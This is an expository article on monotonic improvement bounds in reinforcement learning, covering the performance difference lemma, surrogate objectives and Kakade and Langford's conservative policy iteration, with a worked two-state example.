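# Monotonic improvement bounds in reinforcement learning: conservative policy iteration, safe policy iteration and trust-region methods

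## Why a policy that looks better can perform worse

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. It repeatedly gathers experience, estimates which actions would have led to more reward, and shifts the policy towards them. The new policy can perform much worse than the old one, even when every estimate behind the change was correct.

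A monotonic improvement bound is a lower bound on the change in performance when an agent updates its policy. It depends only on quantities that the agent can estimate before it changes its policy, so the agent can choose an update for which the bound is not negative. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) derived such a bound for an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended it to a much wider class of policies and built the algorithm TRPO on it. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) made the bound tighter.

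According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal can stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is the proxy reward the agent trains on, and the goal is the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. Whether limiting each update helps with a gap between these rewards is a separate question from whether it helps with the agent's estimation errors.

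### States, rewards and returns

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the simulated walking robots on which Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO, the state is a list of positions and velocities, the actions are joint torques, and the reward increases with forward speed.

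A policy $\pi$ assigns to each action $a$ in each state $s$ a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that it collects:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_t,a_t)].$$

A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears in all the bounds and can be read as the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead.

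Three further functions describe how good things are under a given policy, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines them in the usual way. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the return from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference,

$$A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s),$$

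that is, how much the agent gains or loses by taking $a$ once before going back to its usual behaviour. Averaged over the policy's own choice of actions, the advantage is zero in every state, since a policy has no advantage over itself.

The last definition is the discounted state distribution, which records how often a policy visits each state, with less weight on later visits:

$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

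The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. To draw a state from this distribution, Kakade and Langford's algorithm runs the policy, stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and keeps the state where the run stopped.

### The performance difference lemma

Suppose that an agent has been following $\pi$ and considers switching to another policy $\pi'$. The exact change in return is

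$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big].$$

This is the performance difference lemma. Most authors credit it to Kakade and Langford, though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Ronald Howard's 1960 work. The formula averages the old policy's advantages over the states and actions of the new policy.

The proof is short, and the bounds for all three algorithms start from the result. An advantage is the expected value of one step's reward plus the change in value that the step brings about:

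$$A_\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t)\big].$$

Now run the new policy $\pi'$, multiply the advantage at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and add up from step 0 to step $m$. Each value $V_\pi(s_t)$ between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[A_\pi(s_t,a_t)]=\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[R(s_t,a_t)]-\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s_0)]+\gamma^{m+1}\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s_{m+1})].$$

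Many proofs omit the last term, but *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes it out. If rewards are bounded, so are values, and the factor $\gamma^{m+1}$ drives the term to zero as $m$ grows. The first sum on the right then becomes $J(\pi')$. The term $\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s_0)]$ is $J(\pi)$ because both policies start from the same distribution. On the left, collecting the visits to each state gives $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average under $d_{\pi'}$, which proves the lemma.

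If the new policy's actions have a non-negative average advantage in every state, the return cannot fall, because the average over whichever states the new policy visits is also non-negative. If the advantage is positive in some states and negative in others, the result depends on how often the new policy visits each state, which the agent has not yet observed.

Swapping the roles of the two policies does not get rid of the difficulty. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* states the lemma in the swapped form, for tasks of fixed length. In discounted units it reads

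$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_{\pi'}(s,a).$$

Here the states are those the old policy visits, so the agent has already seen them, but the action values are the new policy's and are still unknown. Any exact comparison of the two policies needs some information about the new one.

### The surrogate objective

The way out that all these algorithms take is to accept an approximation. The surrogate objective keeps the old policy's advantages and also keeps the old policy's states:

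$$L_\pi(\pi')=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi},\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The only change from the lemma is that $d_\pi$ replaces $d_{\pi'}$. Kakade and Langford call the expectation on the right the policy advantage of $\pi'$ over $\pi$.

An agent that has just run $\pi$ holds a sample of states from $d_\pi$ and a record of what happened after the actions it took there. It can correct for the new policy's different choice of actions by reweighting, since

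$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A_\pi(s,a)\right].$$

One batch of data therefore serves for every candidate $\pi'$, so the agent can search over millions of candidates without acting again. The distribution $d_{\pi'}$, however, is different for each candidate, and Metelli and colleagues point out that estimating it afresh each time takes a great deal of work. Running a candidate to find out which states it visits also means taking the risk that the agent wanted to assess beforehand.

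Old data do carry some information about the new policy's return. Murphy describes reweighting each trajectory by the product of the ratios $\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ over all its steps, which gives an estimate of $J(\pi')$ that is right on average. But if the new policy favours the actions on some trajectory by a factor of 1.5 at each of 100 steps, that trajectory gets a weight of about $4\times10^{17}$, and the estimate becomes too noisy to use. The surrogate can be estimated in practice because it needs only one ratio per state.

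Even the single ratio requires that the old policy sometimes takes the action in question. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so it provides no data on the others. Kakade and Langford avoid this problem by choosing an action uniformly at random in the sampled state and then following the old policy. This lets the agent estimate what each action is worth, but only in the states that it already visits.

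The surrogate $L_\pi$ is a good guide to $J$ when the policy changes very little. Schulman and colleagues note that, for policies that vary smoothly with their parameters, $L_\pi$ and $J$ have the same value and gradient at $\pi$, so a sufficiently small step that raises one also raises the other. This does not determine how small the step must be.

### A two-state example

In this example, the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent always starts in state 1. In state 1, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while "go" gives a reward of 1.1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, the action "good" gives a reward of 1 and leads back to state 1, while "bad" gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent in state 2.

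The old policy plays "stay" in state 1 and "good" in state 2. It earns 1 at every step, so both states have value 10. The advantage of "go" in state 1 is $1.1+0.9\times10-10=0.1$. The advantage of "bad" in state 2 is $0+0.9\times10-10=-1$. These numbers are exact, with no estimation error.

The new policy plays *go* and *bad*. Since the old policy never leaves state 1, $d_\pi$ puts all its weight there, the policy advantage is 0.1, and the surrogate is $10+10\times0.1=11$, a gain of 1. But the agent actually collects 1.1 on the first step, moves to state 2 and earns nothing after that, so the return falls from 10 to 1.1.

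The lemma gives the same answer when the advantages are averaged over the states the new policy visits. The new policy spends a discounted share of 0.1 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2, so the average advantage is $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times(-1)=-0.89$, and ten times that is $-8.9$. The swapped form of the lemma gives the same result. Under the new policy, playing go in state 1 is worth 1.1 and playing stay once is worth 1.99, so the difference is again $-0.89$.

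It helps to look at all four deterministic policies, always judging them from the data of the first.

| Policy (state 1, state 2) | Surrogate | True return |
|---|---|---|
| stay, good (the old policy) | 10 | 10 |
| stay, bad | 10 | 10 |
| go, good | 11 | 10.53 |
| go, bad | 11 | 1.1 |

The best and worst policies have the same surrogate value because state 2 has zero weight in $d_\pi$. The new policy's behaviour there does not affect the surrogate, so an optimizer that maximizes the surrogate can return a policy with any behaviour in that state.

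*Muesli* (2021), a paper on combining methods of policy optimization, separates the two effects in one line. The true change in return equals the surrogate gain plus a correction for the shift in states:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\big[L_\pi(\pi')-J(\pi)\big]+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d_{\pi'}(s)-d_\pi(s)\big)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

In the example, the first part is $+1$ and the second is $-9.9$. The new policy visits state 2 more often, and the policy has had no training there. According to *Muesli*, this is one of the cases in which the correction can lower performance.

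The same weighting can also make an improvement hard to detect. Kakade and Langford describe a different two-state problem in which an agent learns by following the gradient of its return. As the agent learns in the first state, it stays there more and visits the second less, which slows learning in the second. The share of time in the second state starts at 0.2 and drops as low as $10^{-7}$, and the average reward stays flat for a long time. During that time, every policy change appears to offer almost no advantage, although a much better policy exists.

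### Policy iteration with exact and approximate values

Policy iteration, the oldest method for improving a policy step by step, avoids these failures if it has exact information. It alternates between an evaluation step, which computes $V_\pi$ for the current policy in every state, and an improvement step, which switches every state at once to the greedy action, the one with the highest $Q_\pi(s,a)$. When the rewards and transitions are known, evaluation amounts to solving a set of linear equations.

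The greedy action never has a negative advantage, so by the lemma the return never falls, even if the new policy visits very different states from the old one. Murphy also explains that the process ends because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and each round strictly improves on the last until the greedy policy is the same as the current one, which is then optimal. In the example, one round starting from stay and good leads to go and good, which is already the best possible policy, with a return of 10.53.

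Policy iteration needs correct values everywhere, including in states that the agent never enters. In a problem of realistic size the agent works with an approximation $\tilde V$ from limited data. Suppose that $\tilde V$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, and let the agent choose the greedy action according to $\tilde V$. Kakade and Langford quote the classical guarantee for this case:

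$$V_{\pi'}(s)\ \ge\ V_\pi(s)-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

When the agent compares two actions, it looks one step ahead and adds $\gamma\tilde V$ of the next state to the reward, so its estimate of each action's value is off by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. In the worst case it overrates one action and underrates the other, and picks an action whose true advantage is $-2\gamma\varepsilon$. If it makes that mistake in every state it visits, the total loss is $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by the performance difference lemma. The loss can therefore be 18 times the error in the values when $\gamma=0.9$, and 198 times when $\gamma=0.99$.

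The loss in the two-state example can come very close to this worst case. Suppose the agent underestimates the value of state 1 by 0.56 and overestimates the value of state 2 by the same amount, so its estimates are 9.44 and 10.56 when both true values are 10. In state 2, "good" then appears to be worth $1+0.9\times9.44=9.496$ and "bad" $0.9\times10.56=9.504$. The agent switches to "go" and "bad", and the value of state 2 drops from 10 to 0, a loss of 10 where the guarantee allows up to $18\times0.56=10.08$.

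With errors of 0.55, the agent would have kept "good" in state 2, moved to the optimal policy and raised its return to 10.53. Changing two estimates by 0.01 therefore determines whether the agent ends up with the best policy or the worst. This happens because the greedy choice switches completely from one action to another, however small the difference between their estimated values.

Over many rounds, these jumps produce what the literature calls policy oscillation. Once the agent plays go and bad, it spends time in state 2 and may well estimate both values correctly, at 1.1 and 0. The greedy policy for those values is stay and good, so the return climbs back to 10. But now the agent no longer visits state 2, so its estimate there becomes wrong again and it jumps back to go and bad. The return alternates between 10 and 1.1 for as long as the same error recurs. Metelli and colleagues write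 that in experiments the value typically rises rapidly in the first rounds, then gets stuck or oscillates without further gain. Following earlier work, they attribute this mainly to the discontinuity of the greedy step.

### How far apart two policies are

Both failures depend on how far the new policy moves from the old one. The surrogate becomes inaccurate because the new policy visits different states, and a small estimation error does great harm because the greedy step turns it into a complete change of behaviour. Similar policies visit similar states, so a small change in policy keeps the surrogate close to the true performance. Kakade and Langford keep the change small by mixing a small share of the new policy into the old one. Measuring the size of the change requires a distance between probability distributions, and the field uses two.

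The total variation distance (TV) is half the summed absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|.$$

Total variation (TV) distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. If the old policy plays stay with probability 0.9 and go with probability 0.1, and the new one plays them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. TV also applies to state distributions. In the example, $d_\pi$ is $(1,0)$ and $d_{\pi'}$ is $(0.1,0.9)$, so the distance is 0.9. The correction for the shift in states is at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(d_{\pi'},d_\pi)$ times the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state.

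The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected log ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric. It is 0.037 from the 0.9/0.1 policy to the 0.8/0.2 policy, and 0.044 in the opposite direction. It is infinite when $q$ assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under $p$. The full step from the policy that chooses stay and good to the one that chooses go and bad has a TV distance of 1 and an infinite KL divergence in both states.

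Pinsker's inequality links the two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

For the pair above, the right-hand side is 0.135 and the true distance is 0.1. Schulman and colleagues use the weaker form $\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{KL}$, which makes the penalty in their bound twice as large as necessary. A small KL divergence guarantees a small TV distance, but not the reverse. If the old policy takes some action one time in a hundred and the new policy never takes it, the KL divergence from old to new is infinite, yet the TV distance may be as small as 0.01. A limit on KL is therefore the stricter of the two. If the KL divergence averages 0.01 over the states that the old policy visits, the average TV distance there is at most about 0.07.

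## Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford ask of any learning algorithm whether some measure of performance improves at every step, how hard it is to check that a particular update improves this measure, and what level of performance the algorithm reaches after a reasonable number of updates. They leave out performance in the limit because they care only about policies that an agent can find in a reasonable time.

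Approximate policy iteration does badly on all three questions. Its guarantee only limits how far the return can fall in one round, so no measure of performance is sure to rise and the agent has nothing to check. Policy gradient methods shift a policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the return. They do better on the first question, since a small enough step in that direction always helps, but the direction can be hard to find. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions move the agent away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

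Their own algorithm, conservative policy iteration, keeps the greedy policy of policy iteration but moves only a small part of the way towards it.

### Mixing instead of switching

Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $\pi'$ a roughly greedy one, that is, a policy that mostly picks actions with large advantages over $\pi$. The update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s),$$

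with a step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. One can picture the new policy as a biased coin that the agent tosses before every action. With probability $\alpha$ it acts as $\pi'$ would, and otherwise it acts as it always has. At $\alpha=1$ this is the full switch of policy iteration. For smaller $\alpha$, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most $\alpha$ in every state.

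Write $\mathbb{A}$ for the policy advantage of $\pi'$ over $\pi$. Since $\pi$ has no advantage over itself, the mixture's average advantage in each state is $\alpha$ times that of $\pi'$, and the surrogate objective rises by exactly $\alpha\mathbb{A}/(1-\gamma)$. The error in the surrogate shrinks faster than this as $\alpha$ gets smaller. In the two-state example, the agent loses reward only if it plays "go" and then "bad" on the next step. Each has probability $\alpha$, so the loss carries a factor $\alpha^2$, while the gain from "go" carries only a factor $\alpha$. Kakade and Langford write the change in return as

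$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{A}+O(\alpha^2).$$

If the policy advantage is positive, a small enough step toward $\pi'$ improves performance, even if $\pi'$ picks bad actions in some states. Kakade and Langford's theorem gives an explicit bound on the $\alpha^2$ term.

### The bound and its proof

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of $\pi'$:

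$$\varepsilon=\max_s\Big|\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a)\Big|.$$

Then for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so that returns lie between 0 and the largest reward $R$. The inequality has the same form with or without this scaling, because the return, the policy advantage and $\varepsilon$ all scale by the same factor.

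The proof starts from the performance difference lemma. Write $f(s)=\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A_\pi(s,a)$, which lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Applied to the mixture, the lemma gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)=\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}[f(s_t)].$$

The agent knows how to estimate the average of $f$ over the states that $\pi$ visits, but here the average runs over the states that the mixture visits. To compare them, look at the coin tosses before step $t$. The probability that none of them came up for $\pi'$ is $(1-\alpha)^t$. In that case the agent has so far behaved exactly as $\pi$ does, so the state $s_t$ has exactly the distribution it would have under $\pi$. Let $\rho_t=1-(1-\alpha)^t$ be the probability that at least one toss came up for $\pi'$. Nothing is known about the state in that case, but $f$ is still at least $-\varepsilon$,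 so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}[f(s_t)]\ \ge\ (1-\rho_t)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(s_t)]-\rho_t\varepsilon\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(s_t)]-2\rho_t\varepsilon.$$

The second inequality holds because $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s_t)]$ is at most $\varepsilon$. One $\varepsilon$ accounts for the gain the agent may miss by leaving the familiar states, and the other for the harm it may suffer outside them.

It remains to add up over time. The terms $\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s_t)]$ sum to $\mathbb{A}/(1-\gamma)$ by the definition of the policy advantage. The penalties involve two geometric series:

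$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\rho_t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}=\frac{\alpha\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}.$$

Multiplying by $2\alpha\varepsilon$ gives the penalty in the theorem.

At $\alpha=1$ the bound becomes $(\mathbb{A}-2\gamma\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. As Kakade and Langford note, the penalty has the same form as the loss $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of approximate policy iteration, although $\varepsilon$ is a true advantage here rather than an error in the estimated values.

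Since $1-\gamma(1-\alpha)$ is never smaller than $1-\gamma$, a simpler and slightly weaker bound also holds:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* derive a bound of this kind in a different way. If two policies differ by a total variation distance of at most $\alpha$ in every state, then their discounted state distributions differ by at most $\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. The surrogate's error is therefore at most $\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times a bound on the advantages.

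### The exact gain in the two-state example

The two-state example is small enough to compare the bound with the truth. The old policy plays "stay" and "good", $\pi'$ plays "go" and "bad", and $\gamma=0.9$. Under the mixture, the agent lands in state 2 exactly when its last action came from $\pi'$, because "go" and "bad" both lead to state 2 while "stay" and "good" both lead to state 1. At every step after the start, it is therefore in state 2 with probability $\alpha$, and the discounted share of time that it spends there is $0.9\alpha$. The lemma gives

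$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)=10\,\big[(1-0.9\alpha)\times0.1\alpha-0.9\alpha\times\alpha\big]=\alpha-9.9\alpha^2.$$

Any step size $\alpha$ up to about 0.10 increases the return. The best is about 0.05, which gives a gain of 0.025. At $\alpha=1$, the formula gives the fall of 8.9 from the full switch.

The policy advantage is 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the size of the disadvantage of "bad" in state 2. The simplified bound is then $\alpha-180\alpha^2$, which is positive only for step sizes $\alpha$ below about 0.0056. The bound in the full theorem is positive up to about 0.0058.

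| Step $\alpha$ | Exact change | Full theorem | Simplified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | +0.0024 | +0.0014 | +0.0014 |
| 0.01 | +0.0090 | −0.0065 | −0.0080 |
| 0.05 | +0.025 | −0.26 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | +0.001 | −0.85 | −1.7 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −2.4 | −7.0 |
| 1 | −8.9 | −17 | −179 |

In the example, the coefficient of $\alpha^2$ in the simplified bound is about 18 times too large. Most of this comes from how the proof treats time. The proof counts every step after the first deviation as a step in the worst possible state, and the probability of having deviated at least once grows roughly as $t\alpha$. But a single "good" takes the agent back to state 1, so its probability of being in the wrong state stays at $\alpha$. Summed with discounting, these probabilities differ by a factor of 10, or $1/(1-\gamma)$. The argument through state distributions is loose by the same factor, since it allows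 a distance of $9\alpha$ where the true distance is $0.9\alpha$. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from the advantages. The proof allows for a drop of $2\varepsilon=2$ when the agent moves to a bad state, but the actual drop, from $+0.1$ to $-1$, is 1.1.

No one can remove this slack without knowing more about the problem. Kakade and Langford state that the theorem is exact for every $\alpha$ in some two-state problem, but they do not give the problem. A small change to the running example produces one. Let "go" give a reward of 2, and let "good" leave the agent in state 2 instead of taking it back. The old policy still earns 1 at every step in either state, the advantage of "go" is $+1$, and the advantage of "bad" is still $-1$. The agent now never returns after its first "go", when its average advantage drops by exactly $2\varepsilon$. Every inequality in the proof becomes an equality.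 An agent that knows only $\mathbb{A}$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ cannot tell whether it can recover from a deviation, so a tighter guarantee has to use more information about the policies or the problem, as safe policy iteration does.

### The best step and the guaranteed gain

The quantity $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all states, including those that the agent never visits, so the agent cannot measure it. Kakade and Langford replace it with the largest possible reward $R$, which in their units is also the largest possible advantage, and drop a factor of $\gamma$. The bound is then a parabola in $\alpha$:

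$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha R}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

It is highest at

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R},\qquad\text{where the gain is at least}\qquad\frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a policy advantage of 0.1, the step size is 0.0025 and the gain is at least 0.00125, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 1. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the square of the policy advantage, so reducing the advantage tenfold reduces the guaranteed gain a hundredfold.

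For the two-state example the recommended step is smaller still. The policy advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.01 after multiplying by $1-\gamma$, and the largest reward is 1.1, so $\alpha$ is about 0.00023, some 220 times smaller than the best step. The bound with the true $\varepsilon$ would have allowed a step of 0.0028. The recommended step is smaller than that almost entirely because it replaces $\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 in these units, with 1.1.

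### The algorithm

To turn the theorem into an algorithm, Kakade and Langford assume that the agent has a greedy policy chooser, which takes the current policy $\pi$ and returns a $\pi'$ whose policy advantage is within some tolerance $\tau$ of the largest possible. They treat it as a black box but describe one way to build it. The agent fits a function to the advantages of $\pi$ by regression and then picks the action with the largest fitted advantage in each state. The resulting policy is within the tolerance if the largest error over actions, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits, is below $\tau/2$, because the agent loses at most twice that error in each state.

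This requirement is weaker than that of the classical guarantee for approximate policy iteration, which needs the estimated values to be close to the truth in every state. Here a large error in a rarely visited state does little damage, because the average gives that state little weight and the small step limits the effect of any remaining error.

Each round then has four steps, given here in the units where returns lie between 0 and $R$:

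1. The agent calls the chooser and receives $\pi'$.
2. It estimates the policy advantage of $\pi'$ from fresh runs, to within $\tau/3$.
3. If the estimate is below $2\tau/3$, it stops and returns the current policy.
4. Otherwise it subtracts $\tau/3$ from the estimate for safety, uses the result as $\mathbb{A}$ in the formula for the best step, mixes, and starts again.

To estimate the policy advantage, the agent samples states from $d_\pi$ and tries one of the $n$ actions at random in each, as before. It multiplies the action's observed value by $n\,(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s))$, and the average of these products converges to the policy advantage. Scherrer (2014) notes in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* that reaching one sampled state takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. The number of runs needed grows with $n^2R^2/\tau^2$, because each product can be as large as $nR$.

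The stopping rule makes the rest of the analysis simple. If the agent continues, the estimate is at least $2\tau/3$, so the quantity it uses for the step is at least $\tau/3$, and the guaranteed gain is at least

$$\frac{(\tau/3)^2}{8R}=\frac{\tau^2}{72R}.$$

Returns cannot exceed $R$, so the agent can make at most $72R^2/\tau^2$ such updates. The paper writes this limit as $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$, using $\varepsilon$ for both the tolerance and the largest average advantage in the theorem. When the agent stops, the true policy advantage of $\pi'$ is below $\tau$. Since the chooser's pick is within $\tau$ of the best, no policy has a policy advantage of $2\tau$ or more. All of this holds with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that some estimate was too far off. Running more trajectories makes $\delta$ smaller.

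The limit on calls does not depend on the number of states. With $R=1$, it is 7,200 for $\tau=0.1$ and 720,000 for $\tau=0.01$. The number of runs needed per call also grows as $1/\tau^2$, so the total number of samples grows as $1/\tau^4$. Agarwal et al. (2023), in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, reduced this to $1/\tau^3$ for the same kind of stopping point.

### Why the agent needs a restart distribution

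A policy can be poor even when no other policy has a large policy advantage over it. In the two-state example, the policy that plays "stay" and "bad" receives a reward of 1 at every step and has a return of 10. The value of state 2 is zero under this policy, so "go" has an advantage of $1.1+0-10=-8.9$. In state 2, "good" has an advantage of $1+0.9\times10-0=10$, but the agent never visits that state, so this advantage has no weight in the average under $d_\pi$. No policy has a positive policy advantage, so the algorithm stops at once if it starts from this policy, although "go" and "good" together would give a return of 10.53. The loss is small here, but if "good" gave a reward of 100 instead of 1, the algorithm would still stop at a return of 10 when about 479 was possible.

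Kakade and Langford deal with this by assuming that the agent can restart from states drawn from a restart distribution $\mu$, which can differ from the task's starting-state distribution. This assumption is weaker than having a simulator that can place the agent in any chosen state, but much stronger than requiring the agent to learn from one long trajectory without restarts. If $\mu$ spreads over many states, the agent learns about states that its own policy would seldom reach.

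If $\mu$ starts the agent in each state with probability one half, the policy of "stay" and "bad" spends half its discounted time in state 2. Switching to "good" there now has a policy advantage of 5, so the algorithm continues. The even restart also removes the tie in the original example. When the agent always started in state 1, the policies "go, good" and "go, bad" both had a policy advantage of 0.1 over "stay" and "good". With the even restart, their advantages are 0.095 and 0.045, so a chooser with a tolerance below 0.05 can no longer return the policy that plays "bad".

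The theorem now guarantees that the return from the restart distribution, $J_\mu$, rises at every update, but the return from the distribution $D$ in which the task begins, $J_D$, can fall. Suppose the agent plays "stay" and "bad", and a chooser with a large tolerance proposes "go" and "good". The policy advantage under the even restart is $0.5\times(-8.9)+0.5\times10=0.55$, so a small step raises $J_\mu$. The same step lowers the return of an agent that starts in state 1, because "go" is a bad move while the agent still mostly plays "bad" in state 2. Kakade and Langford concede that no algorithm can in general improve both measures at every update. They suggest mixing some of $D$ into $\mu$, which makes it possible for $J_D$ to rise too, but they do not prove anything about it.

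### What the final policy is worth

What the designer wants is a good $J_D$ at the end, and here the choice of $\mu$ decides how much the guarantee is worth. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy, and suppose that no policy has a policy advantage over $\pi$ of more than $\tau$ under $\mu$. Then

$$J_D(\pi^*)-J_D(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(s)}{d_{\pi,\mu}(s)}\ \le\ \frac{\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

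where the second subscript of $d$ names the distribution in which the runs begin. When the algorithm stops, the bound holds with $2\tau$ in place of $\tau$.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma again. The gap to the optimal policy is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions over the states that the optimal policy visits. In each state, that advantage is at most the largest one available, which is never negative. The agent has made the average of these largest advantages small, but only over the states that its own policy visits. If the optimal policy visits some state 50 times as often as the agent does, an advantage there can count 50 times as much in the gap as in the agent's average. The ratio in the bound is the largest such factor. The second inequality holds because every run starts in a state drawn from $\mu$, so the agent spends at least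 a share $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of its discounted time in each state $s$.

In the two-state example with restarts only in state 1, the ratio is infinite because an optimal policy spends about 47% of its discounted time in state 2, while the policy that chooses "stay" and "bad" spends none there.

The ideal $\mu$ is the state distribution of an optimal policy, which makes the last ratio equal to 1. Langford's page *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis* therefore describes the 2002 paper as reducing reinforcement learning to regression "given an oracle to the optimal state distribution". An agent does not have such an oracle, but a person who knows the task may have a rough idea of which states good behaviour leads to. Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, considers this a mild requirement. Comparable guarantees for approximate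 policy iteration need a distribution that covers every state that any sequence of policies could reach, and he gives a problem in which no such distribution exists, whereas a suitable $\mu$ for conservative policy iteration always exists, though it may be unknown.

The constants are still large. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a perfect $\mu$, guaranteeing a final policy within 0.2 of the optimum by the last inequality requires $\tau=0.001$, and the upper bound on calls to the chooser is then 72 million.

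### The cost in speed and in assumptions

In Scherrer's comparison, the small steps of conservative policy iteration greatly raise the limit on the number of rounds it needs. In unnormalised units, with returns up to 10, $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 0.1 in the greedy step, his bound for approximate policy iteration holds after about 47 rounds, while his limit for conservative policy iteration is 648,000. Conservative policy iteration must also store every policy it has mixed in. Scherrer recommends policy search by dynamic programming, which follows the newest policy for one step, the one before it for the next step, and so on. Its guarantee is similar to that of conservative policy iteration, and it needs about as few rounds as approximate policy iteration, but it must also store all its policies.

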